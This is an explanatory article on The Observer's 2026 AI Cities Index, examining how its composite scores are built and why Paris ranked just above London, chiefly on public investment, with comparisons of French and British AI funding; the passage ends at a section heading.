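# The Observer's AI Cities Index and its ranking of Paris above London

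## What The Observer published in autumn 2026

The AI Cities Index ranks cities by their strength in artificial intelligence (AI). The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, published the first edition, which scored 57 cities in 36 countries, in autumn 2026 and plans to update the index every year. Gulf News, an English-language daily in Dubai, reported that San Francisco came first, followed by New York, Seoul, Beijing, Paris, London, Shenzhen, Shanghai, Tokyo and Singapore.

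Paris finished ahead of London because it did better on investment, where The Observer (2026) placed it third in the world. London did better on the other two parts of the index, innovation and implementation. The gap between their total scores was about 0.19 points according to Atlantico's *Paris capitale européenne de l’IA devant Londres selon un classement… britannique* (2026), or 0.2 according to The Observer's press release.

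Two of the top ten cities are American, two are European and six are in East and Southeast Asia. The Observer published a separate press release about the Asian cities, *East Asian Cities Threaten US AI Dominance* (2026). Abu Dhabi came 11th and Dubai 14th, ahead of Toronto, Tel Aviv and Boston, which are all much older centres of computing.

This was the index's first edition, so it shows that Paris scored higher than London but not whether Paris has been rising or London falling. The Observer's press release is a little misleading when it says that Paris has claimed "Europe's AI crown", "pushing London into sixth place", because this suggests that Paris overtook London. Hannah Schuller, a researcher on the index, is more careful in the same release and calls the two cities "almost neck and neck".

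### How to read a composite index

The AI Cities Index is a composite index, which combines many separate measurements into one score, as university league tables and most rankings of the best cities to live in do. It uses 50 measurements, called indicators. An indicator could be the number of patents that come out of a city, for example, or how well its AI models perform. Some of the 50 are plain numbers, while others come from what The Observer calls qualitative fieldwork, which presumably means that its researchers investigated and judged things they could not simply count.

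The Observer's index uses 50 indicators for each of 57 cities. To make these easier to take in, The Observer sorts the indicators into seven groups, called sub-pillars, and the sub-pillars into three pillars.

The investment pillar has two sub-pillars, public investment from governments and state bodies and private investment from companies and investors. Much of the private investment in young AI companies is venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in return for shares. Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops AI models, has raised both public and private money, since a French state bank holds a stake in it alongside private investors.

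The innovation pillar has three sub-pillars: research, development and commercial ecosystem. Development covers patents, the performance of AI models, and open-source models and datasets. Commercial ecosystem covers a city's AI companies and business activity.

The implementation pillar is about putting AI to work, and its two sub-pillars are infrastructure and operating environment. Infrastructure includes digital networks and computing capacity. Under operating environment, Gulf News lists governance and institutions, dedicated AI bodies and strategies, national policymaking, research centres and highly ranked computer science departments.

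The results for Abu Dhabi and Dubai make a good worked example because Gulf News and the Al Bayan article *أبوظبي ودبي بين أفضل 15 مدينة عالمياً في تبني الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) together cover every sub-pillar. The table gives each city's world rank, with its score in brackets where the newspapers printed one.

| Pillar | Sub-pillar | Abu Dhabi (11th overall) | Dubai (14th overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
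| Investment | Public investment | 6th (36.2) | 4th (63.7) |
| Investment | Private investment | 7th (18.4) | 42nd |
| Innovation | Research | 27th (6.8) | 57th |
| Innovation | Development | 11th (26) | 33rd |
| Innovation | Commercial ecosystem | 30th (4.2) | 33rd |
| Implementation | Infrastructure | 33rd (25.2) | 27th |
| Implementation | Operating environment | 5th (77.9) | 10th (66.6) |

Paris and London rank fifth and sixth in the world, but their scores are nearly the same. Ranks give only the order of the cities, and a smaller gap in rank can be a larger gap in score. In public investment, Dubai is two places above Abu Dhabi and 27.5 points ahead. In operating environment, Abu Dhabi is five places above Dubai but only 11.3 points ahead.

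A given number of points also means different things in different sub-pillars. Abu Dhabi came seventh in private investment with 18.4 points but 33rd in infrastructure with 25.2. Anyone comparing two cities therefore has to compare them within a sub-pillar first.

The table also shows that a total score can hide a city's strengths and weaknesses. Dubai finished 14th of the 57 cities despite coming last in research and 42nd in private investment. A composite index lets a city make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. How far it can do so depends on the weights, meaning the share of the total score that the makers give to each part. A government that wants a rough idea of where its capital stands can use the total, but a student choosing where to do a doctorate in machine learning would be much better off using the research sub-pillar alone. Paris and London are a milder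 example, with different strengths but almost the same total.

### What the index is meant to measure

The Observer calls what it measures AI capacity, meaning a city's "demonstrated ability" to "originate, build, finance and absorb" AI. The four verbs match the three pillars fairly well. Originating and building AI correspond to innovation, financing it to investment, and absorbing it to implementation, which means adopting AI in offices, schools and public services.

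This broad definition explains some results that would otherwise look odd. Dubai's place above Boston is less surprising when public money and government strategy count as well as where the best AI models come from. The definition also helps explain why Seoul is third. Seoul came first in the world on implementation, and The Observer credits its city and national governments with bringing AI into public services and small businesses, whereas reports from San Francisco and New York describe adoption that is still patchy and at the pilot stage.

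"Demonstrated" is the least fitting word in the definition, because it suggests a record of things already done. The Observer describes the innovation pillar as a sign of greater future capacity, and a government strategy, which counts under operating environment, is a plan. It seems fairest to read the index as covering both what cities have achieved and what they have put in place to achieve more.

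The index also uses the word "city" loosely. It counts national policymaking as part of the operating environment, so a city gets some credit for what its country's government does. This is hard to avoid, since a company in Paris is subject to French law and can apply for French state money. But it means that any comparison between Paris and London is partly a comparison between France and the United Kingdom.

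Newspapers have often replaced "AI capacity" with the simpler word "adoption", though not always with the same meaning. Al Bayan's headline puts Abu Dhabi and Dubai among the top 15 cities in the world for adopting AI, using "adoption" to mean the whole index. The Korea Times' *Seoul claims top spot in global AI adoption* (2026) uses it to mean only the implementation pillar, which is how a single headline can rank Seoul first for adoption and third overall. The Observer defines adoption as one of four parts of AI capacity, and London scored higher than Paris on it.

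### The newspaper and its index team

The Observer, founded in 1791, is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. From 1993 it belonged to Guardian Media Group, which also publishes The Guardian. In December 2024 the group's owner, the Scott Trust, confirmed the sale of the paper to Tortoise Media for an undisclosed sum in cash and shares, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*. The trade publication Press Gazette reported that the two sides first agreed the deal while journalists were on strike against it. Tortoise took over on 22 April 2025. The Scott Trust kept an interest in the paper through a nine per cent stake in Tortoise, according to City AM's *Tortoise Media acquires Observer newspaper as deal finalised*.

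Tortoise was much younger than The Observer. James Harding, a former editor of The Times and former director of BBC News, co-founded Tortoise in 2018 as a news website that would publish less and take longer over it. He is now The Observer's editor-in-chief. Tortoise matters to the AI Cities Index because it already had a team that ranked countries by AI capacity. The team's Global AI Index has been running for seven years and covers 93 countries, according to RSA's *The Observer on AI* (2026), which announced a talk the team gave in London in February 2026. After the purchase the Global AI Index became The Observer's, but The Korea Times still called it Tortoise Media's index in October 2026.

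The AI Cities Index applies that older ranking's idea of AI capacity to cities. The work took eight months, with two Abu Dhabi universities as partners and advice from a panel of outside experts. The Observer describes the result as a baseline for tracking later change.

The Observer is based in London, so local pride can hardly explain why it ranked Paris first. Atlantico, a French news and opinion site, emphasized the ranking's origin by putting an ellipsis before the last word of its headline, which reveals that the ranking is British.

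### When the results came out

The index was public by the evening of Thursday 24 September 2026, when Al Bayan, an Arabic-language newspaper in Dubai, ran a story on it. On 5 October, Atlantico published its article on Paris and London, for which it consulted the French economist Julien Pillot.

The Observer issued the two press releases later, on 20 October, without mentioning that the ranking had already been out for almost four weeks. It opened the one on East Asia by announcing that it "has released" the index, so readers could easily mistake 20 October for the launch date. The places that Al Bayan printed in September, with Paris fifth, Singapore tenth and Abu Dhabi 11th, match the later coverage, so the October releases brought new publicity to the same ranking. On 22 October the Seoul city government announced its own third place, and the Korean press then reported it.

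The Observer wrote the two releases for different audiences. One leads with Paris beating London, and the other leads with Asian cities closing in on American ones. Both quote Patricia Clarke, the newspaper's technology editor. Her remarks open and close in nearly the same words, but the middle is about Europe in the first release and East Asia in the second. This isn't improper, but a reader who has seen only one release will get a rather different idea of the main finding. The Observer chose the headline about Paris ranking above London from several that the same table could support.

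Clarke also says in both releases, incorrectly, that this is the first time anyone has mapped the reach of AI below the national level. The software company SAS has ranked British cities outside London for five years, as its *Manchester named UK’s most AI ready city for third year running* (2026) shows, and it also uses the name AI Cities Index. The market research firm Counterpoint Research has a Global AI Cities Index, in which Abu Dhabi rose from eighth in 2025 to third in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi targets AI leadership as TAMM wins global honour* (2026). The Korea Times made the narrower, correct claim that 2026 was the first year in which The Observer itself ranked cities.

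## How the index turns 50 indicators into one score

Makers of composite indexes usually choose what to compare, choose and collect the indicators, convert the results to a common scale, weight them and add them up, in that order. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper about Stanford University's ranking of countries, credits much of the groundwork to guidance that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, helped write in 2008.

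The Observer's press releases describe the pillars and the choice of indicators, and refer readers to a separate methodology document for the rest. They do not give the weights, the method of normalisation (putting different units on a common scale) or the treatment of missing data. The closest guides to those steps are the Global AI Index, from the same team, and the usual practice of other index makers, though the Observer may have done some of them differently.

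### Choosing the cities and the indicators

The press releases also give no criteria for choosing the 57 cities. In *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (Zicari, 2020), Mousavizadeh, who created the Global AI Index, explains how Tortoise chose the 54 countries in its first edition, in 2019. It picked countries that had put AI high on the national agenda, for example by publishing a strategy or appointing a minister, and for which data was starting to appear. A similar approach to cities would favour places whose governments take an active interest in AI.

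Each rank compares a city only with others that The Observer thought worth including. Dubai came 57th in research, but many of the cities left out would presumably do worse. About 40% of the listed cities, or roughly 23, are in Europe, according to The Observer's *Paris Outpaces London as Europe's Top AI City* (2026). They include four British cities and one French city, Paris.

For the indicators, The Observer does publish criteria. Each one had to:

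- relate "sizably" to key developments in AI
- draw on information that is readily available to the public
- use up-to-date sources.

The second criterion makes the index easier for outsiders to check, but it also excludes undisclosed information, such as secret government investment in AI. Mousavizadeh told Zicari that governments had publicly earmarked more than $35 billion for AI and might have set aside many billions more in secret through their defence departments.

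The AI Cities Index has 50 indicators, far fewer than the same team's 2024 Global AI Index, which had 122 according to *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025). One likely reason is that governments and companies publish more figures for countries than for cities. Arcadis, a consultancy that ranks cities on sustainability, starts from the national figure where it has no comparable city data, according to *Disclaimer, authorship and acknowledgements*. If The Observer copied national figures without adjusting them, London, Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh would all score the same on those indicators.

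The two partner universities in Abu Dhabi are Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Khalifa University, according to Gulf News. Universities and research centres count towards operating environment, where Abu Dhabi came fifth. There's no sign that the partners influenced the result, but they have an interest in it.

### How the pillars differ from those of the Global AI Index

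The Observer's two indexes have the same three pillars and the same number of sub-pillars but group the material differently. The table compares the AI Cities Index with the 2024 Global AI Index as Puerta Pereira describes it, with the pillar in brackets.

| What the sub-pillar covers | AI Cities Index, 2026 | Global AI Index, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending on AI | Public investment (investment) | Government strategy (investment) |
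| Government AI strategies | Operating environment (implementation) | Government strategy (investment) |
| Private money | Private investment (investment) | Commercial (investment) |
| AI companies and business activity | Commercial ecosystem (innovation) | Commercial (investment) |
| AI research | Research (innovation) | Research (innovation) |
| Quality of universities | Operating environment (implementation) | Research (innovation) |
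| Patents and open-source models | Development (innovation) | Development (innovation) |
| Networks and computing capacity | Infrastructure (implementation) | Infrastructure (implementation) |
| Skilled workers | No sub-pillar of its own | Talent (implementation) |

The Observer moved the commercial ecosystem sub-pillar from investment to innovation. London came third in the world in this sub-pillar, which now counts towards innovation, where London beat Paris. Under the older arrangement, London's result would have counted towards investment, and Paris's lead on that pillar would have been smaller or might have disappeared. Paris's lead on investment and London's lead on innovation are therefore partly a result of this move.

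The absence of a talent sub-pillar is more surprising, since Mousavizadeh named talent as a priority when she explained the first Global AI Index. In the 2024 edition, the United Kingdom scored 32 for talent and France 25, according to ictt.by's *Информационно-аналитическая справка по отчету «Глобальный индекс ИИ 2024»* (2024), a Russian-language digest of the results. The Observer still mentions "practitioners" in its definition of implementation, so it may have kept some measures of skilled workers under that heading. If it dropped them altogether, the change probably hurt London.

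The Observer also says the investment pillar covers "procedural investments", a term it doesn't explain. Neither sub-pillar has a name that obviously fits the term.

### Filling the gaps in the data

Fifty indicators for 57 cities come to 2,850 values, and some were almost certainly missing. According to Mousavizadeh, about 4.5% of the values in the first Global AI Index were missing. The same share of the AI Cities Index would be about 130 values.

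Her team filled the gaps in four ways, depending on the indicator. It entered zero where a blank most likely meant that a country had none of what was being counted, such as top-ranked competitors on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. For indicators that didn't depend on a country's size, it used the average of the other countries. It used an older figure if there was one, and in some cases it estimated the value from data such as population and economic output.

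These are ordinary methods, but they can give very different answers. A city whose companies don't disclose their funding would score zero under the first method and look typical under the second. Some index makers therefore refuse to rank places with too much missing data. The Global Innovation Index, which ranks 139 economies, requires data for at least 66% of the indicators in each of its two halves, according to the *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025).

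### Putting everything on one scale

Nobody can add euros to patents, so index makers first convert every indicator to the same scale. The most common method is min-max normalisation:

score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the city's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among all the cities. The city with the lowest value gets 0, the city with the highest gets 100, and a city halfway between them gets 50. Open for Business' *City Rating Methodology* gives the same formula on a ten-point scale and reverses it for indicators where a low figure is better.

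A score of 0 therefore means the lowest value in the group, which may be well above zero. If The Observer rescaled its sub-pillars this way, Dubai's research score is 0 because Dubai came last.

The method has a well-known weakness when one value is far above the rest. Suppose four cities attract €1 billion, €3 billion, €5 billion and €101 billion of private investment. The table shows their scores under the plain formula and under two common corrections.

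| City | Investment | Plain min-max | Top value capped | Logarithms first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1bn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | €3bn | 2 | 50 | 24 |
| C | €5bn | 4 | 100 | 35 |
| D | €101bn | 100 | 100 | 100 |

City C has five times as much investment as city A, but under the plain formula only four points separate them. City D's value stretches the scale so far that the other three cities get almost the same score. Capping, which statisticians call winsorising, replaces the extreme value with the next highest, so D counts as if it had €5 billion. Taking logarithms makes each doubling count equally, whether from €1 billion to €2 billion or from €50 billion to €100 billion.

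The scores that Gulf News and Al Bayan published for Abu Dhabi and Dubai suggest that some of The Observer's sub-pillars are stretched in this way. Abu Dhabi came seventh in private investment with 18.4 points, so the 50 cities below it are all in the bottom fifth of the scale. Al Bayan reports that Abu Dhabi scored 4.2 for 30th place in commercial ecosystem, which means 27 cities scored 4.2 or less. Scores also fall steeply near the top in public investment, but they fall much more slowly in operating environment, where tenth place still earned 66.6.

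The same pattern appears in the 2024 Global AI Index. In the commercial sub-pillar, the United States scored 100, China 48, the United Kingdom 25 and France 19, according to ictt.by. In operating environment, the United Kingdom scored 90, Germany 83 and France 70. If the pattern were only about money, I think the explanation would be simple, because money can concentrate in a few places almost without limit.

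The benefit of adding institutions levels off sooner, since a government that already has an AI strategy and an agency to carry it out gains little from a second of either.

Other index makers correct for extreme values. The Global Innovation Index caps up to five values in 23 of its 78 indicators and takes logarithms of another 11, including counts of patents and venture capital investors, as Lagüera González and colleagues report. India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy takes logarithms of patents and investment in its own AI index. Open for Business adjusts the maximum when the average score falls below 3 out of 10. *How AI Is Shaping Intelligent Cities*, by the consultancy BCG, measures some indicators against a percentile, a point that a fixed share of cities fall below, instead of against the top city.

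The plain formula accurately shows how far San Francisco is ahead, but a correction makes it easier to tell the other 56 cities apart, so the right choice depends on what readers want to know.

Scores on such a scale can also change a lot even when a city or country has hardly changed. Singapore came third in the Global AI Index in both 2023 and 2024, but its score fell by 17.7 points to 32. Puerta Pereira notes that changes between editions reflect new methods as well as new data. Anyone who compares the 2026 AI Cities Index with the next edition will need to check whether the method has changed.

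### Weighting and adding up

The last step is usually a weighted average:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the four imaginary cities also have patent scores, 75 for city B and 25 for city C, and that investment has a weight of 0.6 and patents 0.4. Under plain min-max, B gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 75 = 31.2 and C gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 25 = 12.4. With the top investment value capped, B gets 60 and C gets 70, so C overtakes B even though the data and the weights are the same.

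The Global AI Index combines indicators into categories, categories into sub-pillars and sub-pillars into the total, with weights at each stage. Mousavizadeh said that the first set of weights came from a consensus among experts and was "subjectively constructed". She also said her team had found in tests that the weights mattered much less than the data. That is plausible for a ranking in which the United States scored almost twice as much as China, but different weights could more easily change the order of two cities 0.19 points apart.

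Many index makers avoid arguing over weights by weighting everything equally. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, is a simple average of four parts. But equal weights can apply to either pillars or sub-pillars, and the results differ when pillars contain different numbers of sub-pillars. If The Observer's three pillars each count for a third, the two investment sub-pillars get a sixth each and the three innovation sub-pillars a ninth each. If all seven sub-pillars count equally, investment drops from 33% of the total to 29%, and innovation rises to 43%.

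Abu Dhabi's scores show how much the weighting matters. Gulf News published three of the city's seven sub-pillar scores, and Al Bayan published the other four. The same seven scores average 30.4 if the pillars are weighted equally and 27.8 if the sub-pillars are, a difference of 2.6 points. Both figures are only illustrations, since the city's real total depends on The Observer's actual weights.

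Operating environment, at 77.9, supplies about two-fifths of Abu Dhabi's points in both calculations, and research, at 6.8, supplies less than a twentieth. But the sub-pillars with the widest gaps between cities have the most influence on the ranking, whatever their official weights, and operating environment may not be one of them. If nearly every city scores well on a sub-pillar, it raises all their totals and barely changes their order. For this reason the Global Innovation Index uses weights to balance the influence of its parts rather than to show which matter most.

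The Global AI Index also combines scale, which is a country's total AI activity, with intensity, which is that activity relative to the size of its population or economy. In 2024 Singapore scored 16 for scale and 100 for intensity. Weighting scale about five times as heavily as intensity, then rescaling so that the United States gets 100, reproduces the nine totals in the digest to within about 1.5 points. Scale therefore seems to count for far more than intensity in that index. The press releases don't show whether The Observer adjusts its city scores for population.

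### Where a city ends

Unlike a country, which has an official border, a city can mean a municipality, a built-up area or a whole commuter region. The Observer ranks San Jose, the largest city in Silicon Valley, separately from San Francisco and places it among the top five cities for investment. *Seoul ranks third globally in AI cities index, tops AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) gives first place to "the San Francisco Bay Area", a name that normally covers both cities.

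Other rankings draw the lines in different places:

- The consultancy Oliver Wyman also separated the two Californian cities in 2019, with 4.8 million people in San Francisco and 2 million in San Jose, according to The Straits Times' *The Global Cities AI Disruption Index* (2019). It gave London 14.4 million and Paris 12.3 million, figures that cover far more than the cities proper.
- The data company Dealroom treats the Bay Area as one place but lists Cambridge apart from London, as Tech.eu's *London topples Paris to regain European tech top spot* (2026) shows.
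- The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) ranks clusters of inventors and scientists, and in WIPO's *Paris, France* (2024) it counts Amsterdam and Rotterdam as a single cluster.

It is hard to work out where The Observer draws city boundaries. Its release on East Asia lists Samsung and SK Hynix among the chip companies headquartered in Seoul, but Samsung Electronics is based in Suwon and SK Hynix in Icheon, which are separate cities in the surrounding province. Seoul's boundary may therefore be wider than San Francisco's, at least in the press release.

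How The Observer draws one city's boundary also affects other cities' scores. If it merged San Jose into San Francisco, the highest value for private investment would probably rise, and under min-max normalisation every other city's score would fall. In the four-city example, raising city D's investment from €101 billion to €201 billion cuts city C's score from 4 to 2.

The Observer ranks Oxford and Cambridge separately from London, which is reasonable because neither is a suburb of London. But adding their researchers and companies to London's would raise its raw totals, and could easily move London ahead of Paris, which leads by only 0.19 points. An index that adjusted for population might show a smaller effect, because London would gain residents too. Such an adjustment can make a large difference. In WIPO's 2024 figures, Paris ranked 12th in the world by size but 36th by intensity.

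After the boundaries are settled, someone still has to decide which city gets credit for a piece of work. The Global Innovation Index used to assign patents in one of its counts to the home of the first-named applicant, often a company, but in 2025 it switched to the home of the inventor. If a Californian company is the first-named applicant for a patent on a Paris engineer's invention, the old rule credits the United States and the new one credits France. Research papers raise a similar problem. WIPO found that 69% of scientific articles from Paris involved other organisations, and that London was the most common partner city. A paper by a team in both cities could count as one paper for each city or as half a paper for each.

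## The investment scores that put Paris ahead

Paris beat London only on the investment pillar. It ranked third in the world on investment, behind San Francisco and New York, and first on public investment, one of the pillar's two halves. Paris's total score was 0.19 points higher than London's. If the three pillars count equally, Paris's lead on investment was 0.57 points larger than London's combined lead on the other two.

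The Observer supports the result with three sums of money. The largest is the €109bn that President Emmanuel Macron "pledged" at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The others are some €10bn from Bpifrance, France's state investment bank, and the €1.7bn that Mistral AI raised later that year. Most of the €109bn isn't the French state's money, the €10bn is hard to identify precisely, and the Mistral figure was out of date by the time the press release appeared. The release also doesn't specify which of these sums, if any, count towards the score.

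### The €109bn announced in February 2025

Companies and investment funds promised the €109bn that Macron announced. The money is for building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, according to Clubic's *Sommet de Paris sur l'IA* (2026), which summarises the French government's review one year on. LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l'IA* counts 13 operators that had promised to build data centres.

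Much of the money is foreign. Boursorama's *Choose France* (2026) reports that Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, added €10bn in June 2026 to the roughly €20bn it had already committed. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, leads a campus near Paris with a first phase of €7.5bn to €8.5bn, according to Alliancy's *La France s’impose dans la bataille européenne des infrastructures d’IA* (2026). Those two investors' projects make up at least a quarter of the €109bn. Some French public money is involved through Bpifrance, which is a partner in the MGX campus along with Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia.

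The Observer presents the €109bn as an example of "strong state backing". That is fair only if backing includes non-financial help. The French government and RTE, which runs the electricity grid, have set up a fast track that should connect five priority sites within three to four years. Brookfield's head for Europe told journalists that France had a very favourable administration and plenty of nuclear power. The Observer may mean this kind of help by "procedural investments", though that is a guess.

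Most of the building will happen well outside Paris. By February 2026 the French authorities had identified 63 possible sites, and operators had planned construction on 26 of them. LeMagIT names the five that should be able to take at least 700 megawatts each:

- Escaudain, Le Bosquel and the port of Dunkirk, all in Hauts-de-France, the region on the Belgian border
- Fouju and Montereau, both in Île-de-France, the region around Paris, but in Seine-et-Marne on its outer edge.

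Some of this investment has also replaced other investment, so France gains less from it than the headline figure suggests. At Escaudain, an AI data centre replaced one that Amazon had been expected to build for ordinary cloud computing. In Bordeaux, the American company Equinix turned a planned internet hub into an AI campus.

No good figure exists for how much of the €109bn companies have spent. To show progress, the government's review reported instead that more than 75% of the companies had found a site and that they had reserved 5.8 gigawatts of power. The share already spent is probably small. Clubic reports that the campus at Fouju should reach 240 megawatts at the end of 2027 and 700 at the end of 2029. Telepolis' *Francja ma dość. Wyda 110 mld euro na własne SI* reports that Brookfield expects electricity for its project only in 2029.

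Most of a data centre's cost also comes late. The buildings in Bordeaux should cost about €3bn, while filling them with AI servers could cost €12bn. If other sites are similar, about four-fifths of the money goes on equipment that operators have little reason to buy until the buildings are nearly ready.

French totals have grown since then. In June 2026 companies announced €93bn across 71 projects at Choose France, Macron's annual summit for foreign investors. Nearly half was for the first phase of a plan by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, to build data centres in Hauts-de-France. SoftBank may eventually spend €75bn, though Telepolis notes doubts about whether it will. The €93bn can't simply be added to the €109bn, because Alliancy found that some of the June announcements were updates on projects from the 2025 summit. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*,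 points out that France's case rests largely on money Macron doesn't control.

### Bpifrance and the state's own money

Bpifrance is a better example of public investment because it is a state bank that puts its own money into companies. The Observer writes that the bank has "deployed some €10bn to build out France's AI ecosystem", including direct stakes in Mistral, but gives no time period or breakdown for the figure.

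Bpifrance probably hasn't already put €10bn into shares of young AI companies. French AI start-ups raised about €2.6bn from all investors in 2025, including Mistral's €1.7bn. The €10bn therefore probably covers several years, and it may include loans, data centres or money the bank has yet to spend.

Bpifrance's known AI activities vary enormously in size. It is a partner in the multi-billion-euro MGX campus. It also runs Pionniers de l'IA with Inria, the national research institute for computing. This programme funds promising projects that are not yet commercially proven. The first 23 projects received €10m, according to Clubic, or a thousandth of the €10bn.

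The French government plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros directly on AI. Ouazi (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle : Sébastien Lecornu annonce 655 millions d’euros d’investissement*, reports that the prime minister announced €655m for AI in June 2026, along with new tools for public services. The €655m is 0.6% of €109bn. A new supercomputer, Alice Recoque, will cost €554m over five years.

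Macron wants to go much further, and in November 2026 he called for Europe to build a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50bn over five years. Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*, reports that he wants it partly to keep Mistral competitive. His proposal came after the index, and he still has to find the money.

### Whether France really outspends Britain

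The United Kingdom is far ahead of France on one of the few measures that treat the two countries alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds up the AI contracts that European public bodies awarded from 2013 to 2024. The United Kingdom awarded $1.6bn, Germany $505m and France $320m. In 2024 alone, the United Kingdom awarded $454m, more than France awarded in all 12 years.

This doesn't show that Paris's first place is wrong. The count leaves out research grants in Europe, because the data isn't consistently available, and it stops before the French announcements of 2025 and 2026. A contract count also would not normally include a stake like Bpifrance's in Mistral. Many of the contracts are framework agreements, which state the most that a public body might spend, so the British total could be well above what the government paid. The figures suggest that France's strength lies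 in backing companies and infrastructure, while Britain has been the bigger buyer of AI for its own public services.

In more recent announcements, however, the French figure is larger. The British AI minister told SAS that the government had earmarked more than £200m for AI adoption across the country, while Lecornu announced €655m. But the £200m covers only adoption, so it is a poor measure of Britain's total AI spending.

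The answer also depends on what counts as AI investment. The OECD and the European Commission published a common method in September 2025 that includes research, skills, data, computing hardware and changes to how organisations work. Under a definition this broad, a university course in machine learning and a data centre could both count. The Observer should have applied the same definition to both countries, whichever it chose. If it credits Paris with private data centres that the French president announced, it should also credit London with those that British ministers announced.

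### Mistral's financing

Mistral is the strongest evidence for Paris in private investment. In September 2025 it raised €1.7bn in a round that valued it at €11.7bn, which The Observer rounds to €12bn. ASML, a Dutch chip-equipment manufacturer, led the round.

On 8 September 2026 Mistral announced that it had raised another €3bn at a valuation of €21.3bn, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026). Samsung Electronics led the round, which Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026) calls a record. The valuation made Mistral Europe's second most valuable private technology company, according to a Reuters ranking cited in Benin Web TV's *Mistral AI : 3 milliards d’euros levés* (2026).

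FrenchWeb's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* points out that the jump in valuation looks bigger than it is. The €21bn includes the €3bn of new cash, so the company was worth about €18bn before the investment, a rise of about 54% in a year rather than 80%.

The 2026 round probably came too late to count, since the index became public only 16 days after it and The Observer still cited the 2025 round in October. If so, Paris's private score could rise in the next edition even if nothing else changes.

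Mistral's funding is also hard to divide into public and private investment. Investors in its 2026 round included Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the EU-supported Scaleup Europe Fund. Counting the whole round as private investment and Bpifrance's share as public investment would count that share twice. Not all of the money will stay in Paris, either. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company would use it to expand its computing, including its own data centres, according to Exame's *Aposta da Europa contra os EUA e China em IA* (2026).

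### London raised far more private money

Mistral is one company, and London is well ahead in investment across the whole technology sector. Dealroom counts $17.8bn raised by London technology companies in 2025, up 45% on the year before, compared with $5bn of venture capital in Paris.

These totals cover all technology, including financial apps and medical start-ups, so they don't show which city attracts more money for AI. For London, Tech.eu also gives Dealroom's figure for AI alone, which was $7bn in 2025, about two-fifths of the city's total, up from $3.9bn in 2024.

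I have no matching Dealroom figure for Paris, but I can estimate a range. French AI start-ups raised €2.6bn (about $3bn) in 2025, which is the upper limit for Paris. Paris-based Mistral alone raised about $2bn. On these figures, Paris raised between $2bn and $3bn for AI, less than half of London's $7bn.

The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range. The French total seems to include €600m for Helsing, a defence company that Clubic describes as Franco-German, but CNA's *London reclaims top European tech spot from Paris, Dealroom says* (2026) lists Helsing among Munich's companies. Without Helsing, the French total falls to €2bn, and Mistral accounts for 85% of that.

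| Measure | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital for all technology, 2024 | $11bn | $6bn |
| Money raised for all technology, 2025 | $17.8bn | $5bn (venture capital only) |
| Money raised for AI, 2025 | $7bn | $2bn–$3bn (estimate) |
| Foreign technology investment projects, 2025 | 85 | Fewer than 43 |

The 2024 figures come from City AM's *Paris vs London* (2025), and the project counts from a survey by the accounting firm EY, as reported by TechRound. The 2025 totals for all technology may not be entirely comparable. A 45% rise to $17.8bn implies that London raised about $12.3bn in 2024, more than the $11bn of venture capital that City AM gives for that year. The London total may include some money that isn't venture capital, or Dealroom may have revised its data. Neither would come close to explaining the whole gap with Paris.

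Paris's venture capital total for a single year can be misleading because it depends so much on one company. Mistral's €3bn round in 2026 is worth about $3.5bn, equal to 70% of all the venture capital Paris attracted in 2025. London has a broader base of companies, so its total depends less on whether any one of them raises money that year.

### How London can raise more and still score lower

The main reason is that private money is only half of the pillar's structure. If public and private investment count equally, then:

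Paris's lead on investment = ½ × (Paris's lead on public investment − London's lead on private investment)

London could be well ahead on private investment and still lose the pillar, as long as Paris is further ahead on public investment.

Dubai ranked in the world's top ten for investment overall because it came fourth on public investment, which makes up half of the pillar, even though it came only 42nd on private investment. Paris ranked even higher than Dubai on public investment and probably has much more private investment.

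The private scores may also be close together because San Francisco is so far ahead. Suppose The Observer used one private indicator, the money that AI companies raised in 2025, and scored it from 0 to 100 without any correction. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9bn that year. If San Francisco had received half of it, London's $7bn would earn about 5 points and a Paris total of $3bn about 2. London would have raised more than twice as much as Paris but would lead by only 3 points, which Paris could cancel with an equal lead on public investment. Gaps on public investment can be far bigger, as Dubai and Abu Dhabi show.

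This is an inference, and the real scale must be gentler than in the example, because Abu Dhabi's 18.4 points for private investment would take about $26bn in a single year under these assumptions. The Observer probably combines several indicators, adjusts for city size or limits the effect of extreme values.

An adjustment for size could put Paris ahead on private investment. The City of Paris has about 2.1 million residents and Greater London about 9 million. AI investment of $2bn to $3bn in Paris is roughly $950 to $1,400 per resident, against about $780 in London. But with Oliver Wyman's much wider boundaries, London leads with about $490 per resident, against at most $240 in Paris. The Observer's press releases don't give either city's private score, so they don't show which city won that half of the pillar.

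### Whether a capital should get credit for national money

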